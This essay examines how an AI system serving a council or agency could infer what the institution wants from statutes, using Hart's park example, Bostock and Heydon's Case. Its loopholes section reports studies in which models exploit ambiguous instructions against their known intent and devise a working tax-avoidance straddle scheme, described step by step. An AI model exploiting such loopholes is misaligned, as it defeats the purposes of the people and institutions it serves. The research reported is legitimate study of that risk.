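# Inferring what an institution wants from statutes, regulations and mandates

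## Legal texts as evidence of what an institution wants

Statutory interpretation means working out what legislation requires in a particular case. It is necessary because legislators write in general words for cases they have not seen. Courts interpret statutes in public and publish their reasons. Officials do far more interpretation, mostly out of public view, when they decide whether applications fit the rules.

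An AI system that does an official's job also has to infer what an institution wants from legal texts, which fits awkwardly with how developers usually think about serving someone. Normally the system serves a person, estimates what that person wants from their words, choices and corrections (preference inference), and can ask when it is unsure. A system that serves a legislature, a town council or an agency often has nobody to ask, because the institution acts through set procedures, such as a vote or a published rule, and a single councillor cannot speak for the council. The system therefore has to rely on official texts. What the institution "wants" means what those texts direct when read properly, and lawyers have long disagreed about what reading them properly involves.

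The disagreement has begun to reach people who build AI. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey a young field that tries to design AI systems around legal rules, principles and methods. They say developers have so far steered systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mainly towards users' instructions and developers' own interests, while ruling out some harms. They sort the legal alternatives into three pathways: make the content of law a target for the system's behaviour, borrow methods of legal interpretation for its reasoning, or copy legal structures such as the duties an agent owes to the person it acts for. They note that developers who take the first pathway must choose an interpretive method, as well as settle matters such as jurisdiction and enforcement. The options include textualism, the view that a statute means what its enacted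 words conveyed, in context, to a reasonable reader when it passed; purposivism, which reads a statute to carry out the purpose a reasonable legislature would have had in passing it; and intentionalism, the view that a statute means what the enacting legislature actually intended.

Kolt and colleagues do not choose among these, and call their approach to legal theory "ecumenical". That is reasonable in a survey that aims at broad consensus, but a permit office cannot work that way. Any system that reads statutes uses some method of interpretation, even if nobody chose it.

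Earlier legal scholars could mostly ignore the choice because they pictured programmers interpreting a few rules and translating them into code before the system was used. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress in AI has undermined that picture, since the leading models can already reason about laws in natural language with some reliability.

### Law as a limit and law as an instruction

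A builder remodeling a kitchen treats the building code as a limit on what he does for the owner. He learns from the code which wiring he may not install, and he learns everything else from the owner. A municipal building inspector treats the same code as her instructions, because she has no owner to please and her job is to apply it.

O'Keefe and colleagues write mainly about the builder's position. They argue that AI agents, by which they mean systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, should serve their principals (the people they act for) only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. They fear the "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves its principal and it expects to get away with it. They base their proposal on the law of agency, under which an agent has a duty to obey only lawful instructions. For simplicity they assume a single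 human principal, whose wants the agent serves within legal limits, though a footnote concedes that more complicated arrangements are perhaps more likely in reality.

O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI agents is strongest in high-stakes settings such as government, which is also where the assumption fits worst. They write that officials act legitimately only when they use powers that the people granted through law and obey the constraints attached to those powers. If so, an official's statute both limits what she may do and gives her a task. The tasks and powers that a legal text gives to an agency or official are its mandate. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an AI prison warden that forges a physician's note to deny a prisoner medicine, in breach of the US Constitution. A law-following warden would not do that, but a list of things it must not do to prisoners would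 help it very little in running the prison day to day. For that, it would have to read the prison statutes and regulations to find out what they direct it to do.

Two shortcuts that work when the law only limits what a model may do also fail when the law serves as its instructions. The first is to concentrate on a short list of laws. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about foundational law, such as the central parts of constitutional and criminal law, and much less about niche areas, but a model that issues park permits works almost entirely in a niche area. The second is to refuse when in doubt. Declining a legally doubtful errand usually just inconveniences an assistant's user, but a permit model that turns down a doubtful application has decided the case and may have withheld something the applicant had a right to.

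O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an AI system should interpret unclear law, but they weigh two answers. The system might rely on its own considered judgment, but it could then reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and a readiness to act on them might threaten the stability of the legal order. Or it might predict how a court would decide, which ties it to an existing human authority, provided the prediction does not rely on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. But they caution that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court.

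A court that reviews an agency's decision mostly asks whether the agency stayed within the law. A system that takes law as its instructions could therefore predict the court's ruling perfectly and still often have several lawful options, because the prediction would not show which one the institution prefers.

The survey by Kolt and colleagues covers both sides of the distinction. It discusses interpretive method as a choice about how to comply with law, which is the builder's problem. Its worked example of borrowing legal methods is a system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives to a model) containing the words "respect privacy". That text is an instruction, but a company wrote it. In a permit office, the text is both law and instruction. The permit model also has the builder's problem, because it takes its orders from the council's ordinance but must also stay within privacy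 or discrimination law that the council did not write.

### The delivery robot and the park

In an invented case, a town council has passed an ordinance, the local counterpart of a statute. It reads "for the quiet and safety of visitors, no vehicle may enter the park", and it lets the parks department make rules. The department has made a rule that exempts maintenance vehicles and has printed a leaflet that reads "no motors". A company has applied to send a delivery robot through the park, and the AI model that issues park permits must approve or refuse the application. The robot is slow and silent, and its use is commercial.

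The ban on vehicles comes from Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, who used it to argue that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. The core of "vehicle" includes the ordinary car, while the penumbra includes bicycles and roller skates. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that nobody can apply even the core without some idea of what the rule is for. He asked whether the ban would keep out a working army truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial.

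### Which text outranks which

Legal texts form a hierarchy. The names and details vary by country, but the order is much the same in most systems with a written constitution.

| Text | Who makes it | What it must respect | In the park case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The people or a founding body, by a special procedure | No higher domestic law | Rights that the council may not infringe |
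| Statute, or a town's ordinance | A legislature or council, by vote | The constitution, and for a town also state or national statutes | The ban on vehicles and the power to make rules |
| Regulation | An agency, under a power that a statute gives it | The statute and everything above it | The exemption for maintenance vehicles |
| Guidance | An agency, with little formality | All of the above; it usually binds nobody | The leaflet |
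| Internal procedure | Managers inside the agency | All of the above | The permit desk's routine for handling applications |

The order follows from the source of each author's power. O'Keefe and colleagues quote Alexander Hamilton, who argued in the *Federalist* essays defending the draft US Constitution in the 1780s that an act of a delegated authority is void if it contradicts the commission under which that authority acts. He concluded that no legislative act contrary to the Constitution can be valid. The same reasoning applies to lower authorities. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, courts "hold unlawful and set aside" agency actions that are not in accordance with law. A parks department cannot allow by rule what the council has forbidden, unless the council gave it the power to do so.

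That proviso already matters in the park example. The ordinance lets the department make rules but contains nothing about exceptions. If a power to make rules includes a power to grant exemptions, the maintenance rule is valid and the department could write another one for robots. Otherwise, the maintenance rule is invalid and the gardeners' truck has been violating the ordinance.

When legal texts conflict, the higher-ranking one prevails. But rank is a poor measure of how informative a text is about a particular case, because lower-ranking texts tend to be more specific. Of the three texts, only the leaflet mentions motors, and the robot has one. A model that weighted texts by how closely they matched the application would follow the leaflet and refuse, while one that weighted them by authority would start from the ordinance and might never consider the leaflet. Neither approach seems right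 on its own. Where the higher-ranking text is unclear, a lower-ranking one may still be decent evidence of how people who know the park understand the rule.

A single user's messages all carry the same authority, so if a user writes "no vehicles" in the morning and "I only meant motors" in the afternoon, the afternoon message takes precedence. The leaflet cannot correct the ordinance in this way, however recent it is, because its writers lacked the council's power. When statutes have equal rank, lawyers generally let the later prevail over the earlier and the specific over the general. These are two of the rules of thumb they call canons of construction.

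### Ambiguity, vagueness and silence

Official texts give out in different ways, and the differences bear on what a reader can do next.

A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings and the reader has to pick one. In the leaflet, "motors" can mean engines or, in older British usage, cars, and the robot has an engine of sorts but isn't a car. Less obviously, the ordinance's opening words, "For the quiet and safety of visitors", may only explain why the council imposed the ban, or they may restrict it to vehicles that disturb or endanger someone. More context usually helps resolve an ambiguity, such as other sections of the ordinance or the council's wording of similar rules.

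Vagueness is different because a vague word may have only one relevant meaning, with an unclear boundary. "Vehicle" is vague in this sense, and Hart called the area of unclear cases the penumbra. No dictionary will settle whether a knee-high robot on six wheels is a vehicle. Somebody has to draw a line, and people usually argue about who should draw it and what should guide the decision.

A text is silent on a question when nothing in it addresses that question. None of the three park texts covers how many robots a company may send or at what hours. Silence is the hardest of these to read as evidence, because the council may have deliberately left the matter to the department, meant to allow whatever it did not forbid, or not thought about the matter.

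Kolt and colleagues use "ambiguity" loosely to cover most kinds of unclear text. Their examples of ambiguous principles, "uphold fairness" and "respect privacy", are mainly vague, because everyone knows roughly what the words mean but not exactly what they cover. With one user, the distinction between vagueness and ambiguity hardly matters, since the remedy for both is to ask the user. A permit model has no such general remedy, and if it treats all unclear text as one kind of problem, it may try to infer a hidden meaning where the council left a decision unmade.

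The robot is also not typical of the model's work. Most people who want to bring a vehicle into a park want to bring a car, which the rule clearly covers. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart aimed his example at the legal realists, scholars who stressed how indeterminate legal rules are. Hart thought many of them had spent too long with difficult appeal cases and had underestimated how often rules work without trouble. One realist, Karl Llewellyn, had conceded as much, saying that litigated cases bear the same relation to disputes in general as homicidal mania does to normal life.

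### Three meanings of "intent"

People who say that an interpreter should follow the legislature's intent can mean at least three different things.

1. What the authors meant their words to convey. The council meant to communicate that vehicles must stay out of the park.
2. How the authors expected the words to apply. Councillors presumably had cars and motorcycles in mind, and perhaps a particular van.
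3. The result the authors hoped for. They hoped for a park where visitors have quiet and do not get run over.

What a council means to convey, what it expects and what result it hopes for usually agree, so people use one word for all three. They differ when something unexpected turns up, like the robot. It may well be a vehicle in the sense the council meant, but probably nobody expected it, and letting it in might not harm the result the council hoped for.

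The second meaning is the easiest to misuse. Authors choose general words to cover cases they have not pictured, so the ban may cover a delivery robot even if no councillor pictured one, just as it covers a car model launched after the vote. Expectations can also be wrong, as when legislators assume that a rule will cover a certain practice but the words they voted for do not.

In another of Fuller's examples, these meanings lead to different results. A statute makes it a misdemeanour, with a five-dollar fine, to sleep in any railway station. Police bring two men before a judge. One is a passenger who was waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train and dozed off sitting upright. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but was arrested before he fell asleep. If "sleep" has its ordinary meaning, the passenger is guilty and the man with the blanket is not. If the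 statute's backers hoped to keep benches free for travellers, they were after the man with the blanket. Fuller supposes that most readers will picture a dishevelled tramp stretched out on a bench, and if that is what the backers expected, neither man quite matches. Fuller himself used the example to ask whether a judge who fines the second man and frees the first has been unfaithful to the law.

The same split occurs with one person. A user tells an assistant to delete the old log files, expecting there to be three and hoping to free some disk space. There are three hundred, and an auditor needs most of them. The instruction covers all three hundred, the user expected to delete only three, and deleting something else would also free the space. A sensible assistant stops and asks, and the user's answer settles the matter.

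Schauer notes in a footnote on Fuller that the purpose a reasonable person might see a reasonable law as serving is very different from the intentions or mental states of the people who drafted or enacted it. The third meaning therefore covers both the result that actual councillors hoped for, which is a fact about them and may be hard to discover, and the result that a reader attributes to the ordinance because it makes sense of the text. Purposivists who follow Fuller look for the attributed result. Textualists treat the first meaning in a similar way, asking what the words conveyed to a reasonable reader, and can leave aside what any councillor privately meant. Only intentionalists need to find out what the legislators actually intended.

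In the park example, the attributed purpose seems easy to find because the council wrote it into the ordinance's opening clause, which mentions quiet and safety. The robot is silent and slow enough to be fairly safe, which favours the permit. This doesn't settle whether a purpose written into the text may narrow the flat ban that follows it, or whether the choice belongs to the department, which has the power to make rules but has made none about robots.

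## Following the enacted words

A textualist would begin the robot application with the words "no vehicle may enter the park" and at first put aside the fact that this robot is quiet. Two judges did the most to shape the modern American version of this view. Frank Easterbrook published "Statutes' Domains" in 1983, before he became a judge. *Statutes' Domains and Judges' Prerogatives*, a later essay on his work, describes the article as a widely recognised foundation of textualism. Antonin Scalia, who sat on the US Supreme Court from 1986 to 2016, set out the method at length in *Reading Law* (2012), written with the lexicographer Bryan Garner.

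### Why only the words

Under the US Constitution, a bill normally becomes federal law when both houses of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it. Members vote on that text, not on the speeches in its favour or the sponsor's hopes, and those who vote yes may disagree about both. A judge who enforces a hope missing from the text therefore enforces something that nobody enacted. Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on this argument in the US Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a case about job discrimination. He wrote that only the words on the page are the law that Congress adopted and the president approved, so judges who add to them or update them risk amending statutes without a vote. He added that people rely on those words to know their rights and duties.

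A column on the legal website FindLaw replies that judges who consult legislative history (the record of a bill's passage, such as committee reports and debates) treat it as evidence of what unclear words mean, not as law. They use dictionaries in the same way, and nobody objects that Congress never enacted those. This seems right as far as it goes, since a rule about which text is law doesn't determine what a reader may use to understand it.

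But dictionary editors have no stake in the bill. John Manning, a law professor who had clerked for Scalia, argued in 1997 that when courts defer to committee reports, a fraction of Congress can put into a report what it could not get through both houses. A permit model that reads council minutes would allow the same thing. A councillor who knew this could say for the record that the ban does not cover robots, and so create an exemption that should require a majority vote.

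Textualists also think that a statute's limits deserve as much respect as its aims. Their favourite authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rodriguez v. United States* (1987). Police arrested Gloria Rodriguez for selling cocaine, then arrested her again for selling heroin while she was on release. A 1984 act required at least two extra years in prison for anyone who committed a felony while on release. The trial judge used a power from an older statute to suspend those two years and give her probation. An appeals court held that the new act had removed that power, partly because Congress had wanted to reduce crime by people on release and to narrow judges' discretion.

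The Supreme Court reversed, on the ground that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs". Legislators have to decide which competing values they will sacrifice for an objective and which they will keep. A judge who assumes that whatever furthers the main objective must be the law overrides that decision. (The opinion is not purely textualist. The justices also cited a Senate report, which noted that judges could suspend minimum sentences of this kind.)

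The limits matter because legislators bargain over them. Suppose two councillors wanted to keep bicycles and loud music out of the park too, three refused, and all five settled on "no vehicle". A reader who extends the ban to anything that disturbs the quiet gives the two councillors what they failed to win. Nelson (2005), replying to Manning, traces some of the textualists' caution to public choice theory, which assumes that legislators and interest groups pursue their own ends. The theory has made textualists less willing than intentionalists to believe that a federal statute reflects a shared policy goal beyond its terms.

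If textualists are right about bargains, a rule's stated aim can be a worse proxy for what the institution wants than its wording. AI developers usually have the opposite worry. They fear that the goal they wrote down is a proxy objective, meaning one that stands in for the true goal and matches it only in the situations its author had in mind, so they want the system to look past the wording to the aim. But the council's stated aim of "quiet and safety" leaves out everything for which it was willing to give up some of both, such as dogs, footballs and small children, and a model that maximised that aim would keep everyone out of the park.

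In 1983, Easterbrook further concluded that judges should apply a statute only to cases that its framers anticipated and expressly resolved, unless it plainly gives courts the power to develop the law. Outside those cases, he argued, a judge should hold the statute inapplicable rather than guess what the legislature would have done, because the legislature has done nothing about them.

Finally, textualists worry that judges will find their own preferences in legislative history. As Easterbrook (1994), by then a judge, said, "We hear in the debates what we prefer to hear". Judges' preferences differ widely, and they can give each case only brief attention. Easterbrook offered this as a caution and did not rule out using legislative history.

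In *What Is Textualism?*, Nelson argues that, within certain constraints, all mainstream interpreters seek the meaning the enacting legislature intended. Textualists expect to get closer to it with a relatively rule-based method than with one that weighs everything at once. On this account, textualism rests partly on the assumption that readers with fewer permitted sources have fewer ways to fool themselves. That assumption seems stronger for a language model than for a judge, because a model can search ten thousand pages of debate in moments and will usually find a passage that supports whichever answer it was already likely to give.

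### Ordinary meaning, context and canons

Textualists start with ordinary meaning, what a competent speaker of the language would take a text to say. Manning, quoted in Selby's *Must Courts Respect Hidden Legislative Bargains*, describes their imagined reader as a "skilled, objectively reasonable user of words". That reader does not take words literally. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), which Gorsuch recounts in *Bostock*, the Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1919 act on the theft of motor vehicles covered aeroplanes. The justices accepted that "vehicle" could literally mean a conveyance working on land, water or air, but held that in everyday speech, and in the context of that act, it meant something that moves on land.

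Readers next look at context. If another section of the park ordinance required every "vehicle" to display a number plate, a reader would have good reason to think that the word meant things that carry number plates. Manning (2006) argues in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?* that both camps read statutes in context, but textualists give priority to contextual evidence about how reasonable people use words, while purposivists give priority to contextual evidence about how reasonable people would deal with the problem behind the statute.

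If doubt remains, the reader turns to the canons of construction. Some concern grammar and drafting habits, and others rest on assumptions about how legislatures behave. Four of them show the range:

- Readers presume that drafters meant a difference in wording. If an ordinance bans "motor vehicles" from the square and "vehicles" from the park, the park ban also covers carts without motors.
- A later law does not cancel an earlier one by implication unless the two clearly conflict. A new ordinance "to encourage local deliveries" does not lift the ban on vehicles.
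- A general word at the end of a list covers things like those in the list. "Cars, motorcycles and other vehicles" probably leaves out wheelbarrows.
- Legislatures do not hide large changes in minor provisions. A clause about trimming hedges does not authorise a road through the park.

In *Rodriguez*, the justices relied heavily on the first two canons. Congress had amended neighbouring provisions to stop judges from suspending sentences but had not amended this one, which suggested that the difference was deliberate. The justices also found that the new minimum sentence did not conflict with the old power in a way that would justify treating that power as repealed.

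Canons can conflict, and there is no agreement on how to weigh them. Easterbrook (2017), in *The Absence of Method in Statutory Interpretation*, counts fifty-seven approved canons in Scalia and Garner's book and notes that Scalia and Garner repeatedly call individual canons less than definitive because context matters. He sees no algorithm there that would let an expert system replace judges. Unlike an expert system, a language model can weigh context without explicit rules. But two models could still apply the same canons and reach different readings, and their operators would have no agreed way to tell which model had made a mistake.

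The permit model would first work out what people understood "vehicle" to mean when the council passed the ordinance. A dictionary might define it as "a thing for transporting people or goods", which covers the robot but also prams and shopping trolleys. Hardly anyone would read the sign at the gate that way, so the literal sense is too wide, as it was for the aeroplane. Scalia and Garner discuss Hart's park and suggest that "vehicle" there means a sizeable wheeled conveyance, whether or not it has a motor. On that reading, the application depends on whether a knee-high machine is large enough.

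The ordinance's opening words about quiet and safety help a little. A textualist may use a stated purpose to choose between two possible senses of a word, and this purpose favours limiting "vehicle" to things that make noise or could hurt someone. But a stated purpose cannot narrow a clear ban, so a silent electric car is still banned because it is a vehicle. The council's failure to mention robots does not create an exception for them either, since, as Gorsuch wrote in *Bostock*, there is no "canon of donut holes".

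This robot is closer in size and speed to a pram than to a car, so the better textualist reading is probably that the ban does not cover it. Following Easterbrook, the model would not then extend the ban on the theory that the council would have disliked delivery robots if it had thought about them. The department could still regulate robots if its rulemaking power covers them.

### The same words and opposite results

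A textualist who thinks the robot is a vehicle would have to argue about the word too, which is supposed to be the method's great advantage. *Bostock* is the hardest case for that claim because both sides said they were following the text.

Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, soon after he joined a gay softball league. The U.S. Supreme Court decided his case together with two similar ones, one of which concerned a transgender woman. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids an employer to discriminate against an individual "because of such individual's … sex". The Court held, by six votes to three, that an employer who fires someone merely for being gay or transgender violates Title VII.

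Gorsuch built the majority's rule one term at a time. He assumed, as the employers wanted, that "sex" meant only biological sex. "Because of" meant "by reason of", which lawyers test by changing one thing and seeing whether the outcome changes. "Discriminate against" meant treating someone worse than others in a similar position, and the repeated word "individual" meant that the comparison was between persons rather than between men and women as groups. He then imagined two employees, both attracted to men, who differ only in that one is a man and the other a woman. An employer that fires the man for being attracted to men fires him for a trait it accepts in the woman. He would have kept his job if he had been a woman, so his sex was one of the causes of his firing.

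The employers objected that this comparison changes sexual orientation as well as sex, because it replaces a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men. They argued that the right comparison was with a woman attracted to women, whom they would also have fired. Gorsuch answered with the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. If he turned down a woman who applied to be a mechanic, he could likewise argue that she should be compared with a man who applied to be a secretary, whom he would also turn down, but nobody thinks he would win.

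Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, agreed with the majority about the meaning of "sex" but denied that its conclusion followed. He argued that the majority opinion claimed to be textualist but was not. He cited Scalia and Garner for the principle that terms "mean what they conveyed to reasonable people at the time they were written". If someone had surveyed every living American in 1964, he wrote, it would have been hard to find any who thought that sex discrimination meant discrimination because of sexual orientation. Until 2017, every federal appeals court that considered the question had read the statute his way.

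Gorsuch and Alito both looked for the public meaning of the text in 1964. Gorsuch settled the meaning of each term, combined the terms into a rule and applied the rule whether or not anyone had expected the result. Alito asked what the whole phrase would have conveyed, and treated people's views about which cases it covered as evidence of its meaning. Gorsuch thought this amounted to relying on the legislators' expectations. He asked how many people would have to foresee an application before it counted as expected, and noted that gay and transgender employees had begun filing complaints not long after the act passed. He accepted that a phrase can mean something different from its words taken one by one, but said that neither the employers nor the dissents had offered such a meaning here. Easterbrook's 1983 rule, which confined statutes to the cases their framers anticipated, seems closer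 to Alito's approach.

Nourse (2019) observed, after the Supreme Court's 2018 decisions, that justices who shared a method still reached different results. She contrasts hard textualists such as Scalia and Gorsuch, who insist that the text can answer every case, with more pluralistic textualists such as Elena Kagan and Stephen Breyer. Even that division did not predict the votes in *Bostock*, where Kagan and Breyer joined Gorsuch's opinion and a dissenter quoted Scalia's book against them.

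Attention to the text restricts the arguments readers can use, though less than textualists sometimes say. Gorsuch and Alito each had to defend a claim about what English words meant in 1964, which other people can check against dictionaries, court decisions and newspapers of the time. Readers can still reach different results, and they may still be able to reach the results they like.

"Follow the text" is an incomplete instruction for a permit office. A model that interpreted each term separately might define a vehicle as a thing on wheels that carries goods and refuse the robot, while one that interpreted the whole sentence as people reading it at the gate would understand it might let the robot in.

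### Loopholes

A system that searches hard for ways to reach a goal and treats the wording of the law as its only limit will tend to find readings that comply with it but defeat the law's purpose. Researchers have looked for this most closely in tax law.

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, collected 36 known American schemes for reducing tax. Of these, 21 relied on clever use of the legal text, and the others delayed tax or shifted income to someone who pays less. The researchers gave language models the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a complete scheme. A tax expert gave top marks, which required a scheme to be legally workable and commercially realistic, to 11 of the 36 answers from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, and the much stronger models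 released since would probably score at least as well.

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. A taxpayer holds the largest share of a pooled investment fund. The fund buys a straddle, a pair of opposite bets in which one side gains what the other loses. It sells the losing side first, so most of the loss passes to the taxpayer. The other investors then put in more money, which increases their shares, so most of the gain passes to them when the fund sells the winning side. The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer has a large loss to set against other income. The scheme avoids Congress's restrictions on straddles because both sales fall within one tax year.

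The models were worse at rejecting bad schemes. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 schemes so that no expert would think it could work, then asked newer models whether the altered scheme was at least "viable", which corresponds roughly to having a reasonable legal basis. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20 of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14 and o3 12. All three rejected every altered scheme when asked whether it was "correct", but the researchers had revised the altered steps until this happened. An office that uses a model to screen applications should therefore ask it whether the applicant's reading is right, because a model asked only whether the reading is arguable may accept a baseless one.

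A gap in the wording does harm only when someone has a reason to use it. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models such a reason in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*. In one test, they told a model to keep as many objects, such as gold rings or pencils, as it could while complying with the user, who then asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. In a separate multiple-choice test, the same model answered every time that the user wanted more than one, so it could identify the intended meaning and still act on a different one.

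Another of their tests used ambiguous tax rules of the form "A and B or C", where the result depends on how the reader groups the conditions. The researchers asked for the lowest tax bill and swapped the high and low rates between versions, so that a model that always grouped the conditions the same way would gain nothing on average. The larger models tended to switch to whichever grouping gave the lower bill, but even the most consistent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell far short of doing so every time.

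When Choi and colleagues asked what the government would prefer, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered less than 40% of the time that it would want the client to pay more. Many of the models' written explanations cited wider economic effects, and some cited the Laffer curve, the idea that high enough tax rates reduce revenue. The rule mentioned none of this. The models had given the government a purpose based on general economic argument, much as the textualist Easterbrook feared judges would do from legislative debates.

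Textualists can reasonably answer part of the loophole objection by saying that it describes literalism, not their own method. Nelson writes that no textualist favours isolating statutory language from its context. A reasonable reader understands that one ring is not enough to meet a request for "some gold rings", so the model that handed over one misread the request by the textualists' own standard. How well language models can apply that standard to rules has to be tested directly, by examining their sense of ordinary meaning.

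The reply works less well for "A and B or C", because a reasonable reader may find both groupings natural and context may not favour either. Textualism can at least require the model to choose a grouping before it looks at who gains, and to keep that grouping when the rates are reversed. A permit office can also reduce the model's incentive to prefer whichever reading closes the file by not giving it a target for clearing applications quickly.

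Neither remedy works against the investment fund scheme, because it combines provisions that each have their ordinary meaning to produce a result that surprises everyone. Gorsuch reasoned in *Bostock* that an unexpected application shows only how broad a statute is. That reasoning protected employees, but a taxpayer's lawyer can use it to defend a surprising use of a broad deduction.

Textualists would send the problem back to the legislature, and AI may make that answer more practical than it used to be. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) exposed a loophole by running simulated taxpayers through a formal version of the rules. They propose that governments or outside groups test every new law this way. They say the main bottleneck is translating legal rules into code, which even the larger language models did too poorly. *LLM-Assisted Formalization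 Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports a similar weakness in GPT-4o, which detected a known inconsistency in the US tax code under only one of three prompting strategies. The paper recommends using models to help translate statutes into formal rules and conventional software to do the checking. Legislatures can also pass general rules against abuse. In 2010 Congress wrote into the tax code a requirement that certain transactions have economic substance, and a textualist will enforce that as readily as any other provision.

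This doesn't settle what happens before anyone amends the law. Suppose the delivery company comes back with a six-legged walking machine the size of a van. A textualist might say that ordinary speakers would still call it a vehicle. But if a vehicle must have wheels, as Scalia and Garner's definition requires, the permit model would have to let the machine in and report the gap to the council. Visitors would share the paths with it until the council voted.

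## Reconstructing the purpose behind the words

A purposivist would keep the six-legged machine out of the park without waiting for the council to vote again. The council banned vehicles because of what they do to people on the paths, and a walking machine the size of a van would do the same things. The word "vehicle" can be read to include the machine, and that reading serves the purpose of the ban.

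Brannon (2023), in *Statutory Interpretation*, explains that purposivists and textualists both accept that the legislature is supreme, but disagree about how judges can best respect that. Purposivists start from the fact that legislatures pass laws to change something. If an official applies a law's words in a way that leaves the problem untouched or makes it worse, it is hard to see how she has served the legislators who passed it.

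### The mischief and the remedy

English judges set out an early version of the method in *Heydon's Case* (1584). A religious college in Devon had granted land to a father and son named Ware for their lives. In 1539 it leased the same land to Heydon for eighty years, then surrendered all its property to Henry VIII, who was dissolving the religious houses. Parliament had voided recent leases by such houses if someone else already held an "estate or interest for life" in the land. The Wares held theirs by copyhold, a customary tenure that was formally at the will of the lord of the manor, and the lawyers argued at length about whether copyhold counted as such an estate or interest.

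The judges resolved that a court interpreting any statute must consider four questions:

1. What was the common law, the law made by judges, before the act?
2. What "mischief and defect" did the common law fail to deal with?
3. What remedy did Parliament choose?
4. What was the true reason for that remedy?

A court should then choose the reading that suppresses the mischief and advances the remedy. Before the act, religious houses could grant leases of any length, and they granted long and unreasonable ones when they saw that the king would dissolve them. Parliament voided new leases of land in which someone already had an interest, because a house had no need to grant a new lease while the existing interest lasted. An eighty-year lease on top of a copyhold for two lives was the kind of doubling Parliament meant to stop. The judges therefore counted the copyhold as an estate for life, which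 made Heydon's lease void.

Heydon had agreed to pay the customary rents, so he was not getting the land cheaply. He lost anyway, because Parliament had also chosen to target overlapping interests in the same land. Asking what remedy Parliament chose keeps a judge from addressing the mischief by whatever means she likes.

The judges added that courts should suppress "subtle inventions and evasions", and the ability to do so is purposivism's main advantage over reading only the words. The lawyer Edward Coke printed an example in the same volume of reports as *Heydon's Case*. Thomas Smith rented a house and other land from Richard Fermor. An act of Henry VII's reign let people clear away rival claims to land through a public court procedure called a fine, if nobody objected within five years. Smith used the procedure on Fermor's land but kept paying rent, so Fermor had little reason to suspect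 anything. Once the five years and the lease had run out, Smith claimed the land. In 1602 all but two of the assembled judges ruled for Fermor. They pointed out that the act's preamble described fines as a way to avoid "strifes and debates", and Smith had used one to start a dispute where there was none. They also relied on the common law's hostility to fraud.

These judges gave Fermor the kind of protection that Congress later gave the tax authorities with its economic-substance rule, but they did so without a statutory amendment.

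### A reasonable legislature

The modern American version comes from Henry Hart (unrelated to H. L. A. Hart, who devised the vehicles-in-the-park example) and Albert Sacks. Their teaching materials, *The Legal Process*, circulated at Harvard Law School from 1958 but were not published in their lifetimes. Kennedy (2022), in *Utopian Rationalism in American Legal Thought*, calls the materials a major influence on American legal thought until the early 1970s. He reads them as an answer to the question of why unelected judges in a democracy should have any power to make law. Hart and Sacks answered by dividing the work among institutions according to what each does well.

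In *The Legal Process*, Henry Hart and Albert Sacks told judges to assume, unless the contrary unmistakably appeared, that the legislature was "made up of reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably". Under their method, a judge first decides what purpose to attribute to the statute and then reads the disputed words to carry it out. She must not give the words a meaning they will not bear, and she must respect any established policy that requires the legislature to speak clearly, such as the one against creating crimes by implication.

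The presumption that a legislature is sensible spares the judge from finding out why each legislator voted as he did. One councillor may have supported the park ban because her brother-in-law disliked the traffic, but that has no bearing on how to apply it. An assistant would do poorly to presume the same about a user, because it is trying to serve that person's actual preferences. If someone wants purple headings in a tax report, the assistant should supply them, even if few reasonable people would want them. A legislature's actual preferences are much harder to find, so Hart and Sacks substitute those of an imagined sensible legislature. But legislatures do pass foolish and self-serving laws, and a reader who presumes good sense will improve them without saying so. Textualists add that she will also undo legislative bargains in the process.

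In *Purposive Interpretation in Law* (2005), Aharon Barak, president of Israel's Supreme Court from 1995 to 2006, distinguishes the subjective purpose, which the actual author had, from the objective purpose, which a reasonable author would have had and which at its most abstract includes the basic values of the legal system. The interpreter weighs both, giving most weight to the dead person's actual wishes when reading a will and to the objective purpose when reading a constitution. Statutes fall between, and the older the statute, the less its authors' own aims count. For Barak, too, the language limits what the interpreter may choose. A user's instruction is close to a will, since the user's actual wishes matter most. The park ordinance is less like a will, and its authors' aims would count for less as the decades passed.

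Robert Katzmann, a political scientist who became a federal appeals judge, thought judges should pay more attention to how legislators work. He pointed out in *Judging Statutes* (2014) that members of Congress and their staff often rely on committee reports to learn what is in a long bill, and that agencies use the same reports when they carry out the law. A court that refuses to read these reports discards the explanation that members and their staff used. Katzmann trusted reports by the committees responsible for a bill, and statements by the members managing it, much more than a stray speech.

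Federal law let parents who won disputes over special education recover "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". The House-Senate committee that settled the final text wrote in its report that this phrase included expert witnesses' fees, so Katzmann's court awarded those fees in a 2005 case. The Supreme Court reversed the next year, holding that the text did not give states clear enough notice of what they would owe if they took the federal money. If a single client had attached that explanation to an instruction, the client would expect an assistant to follow it.

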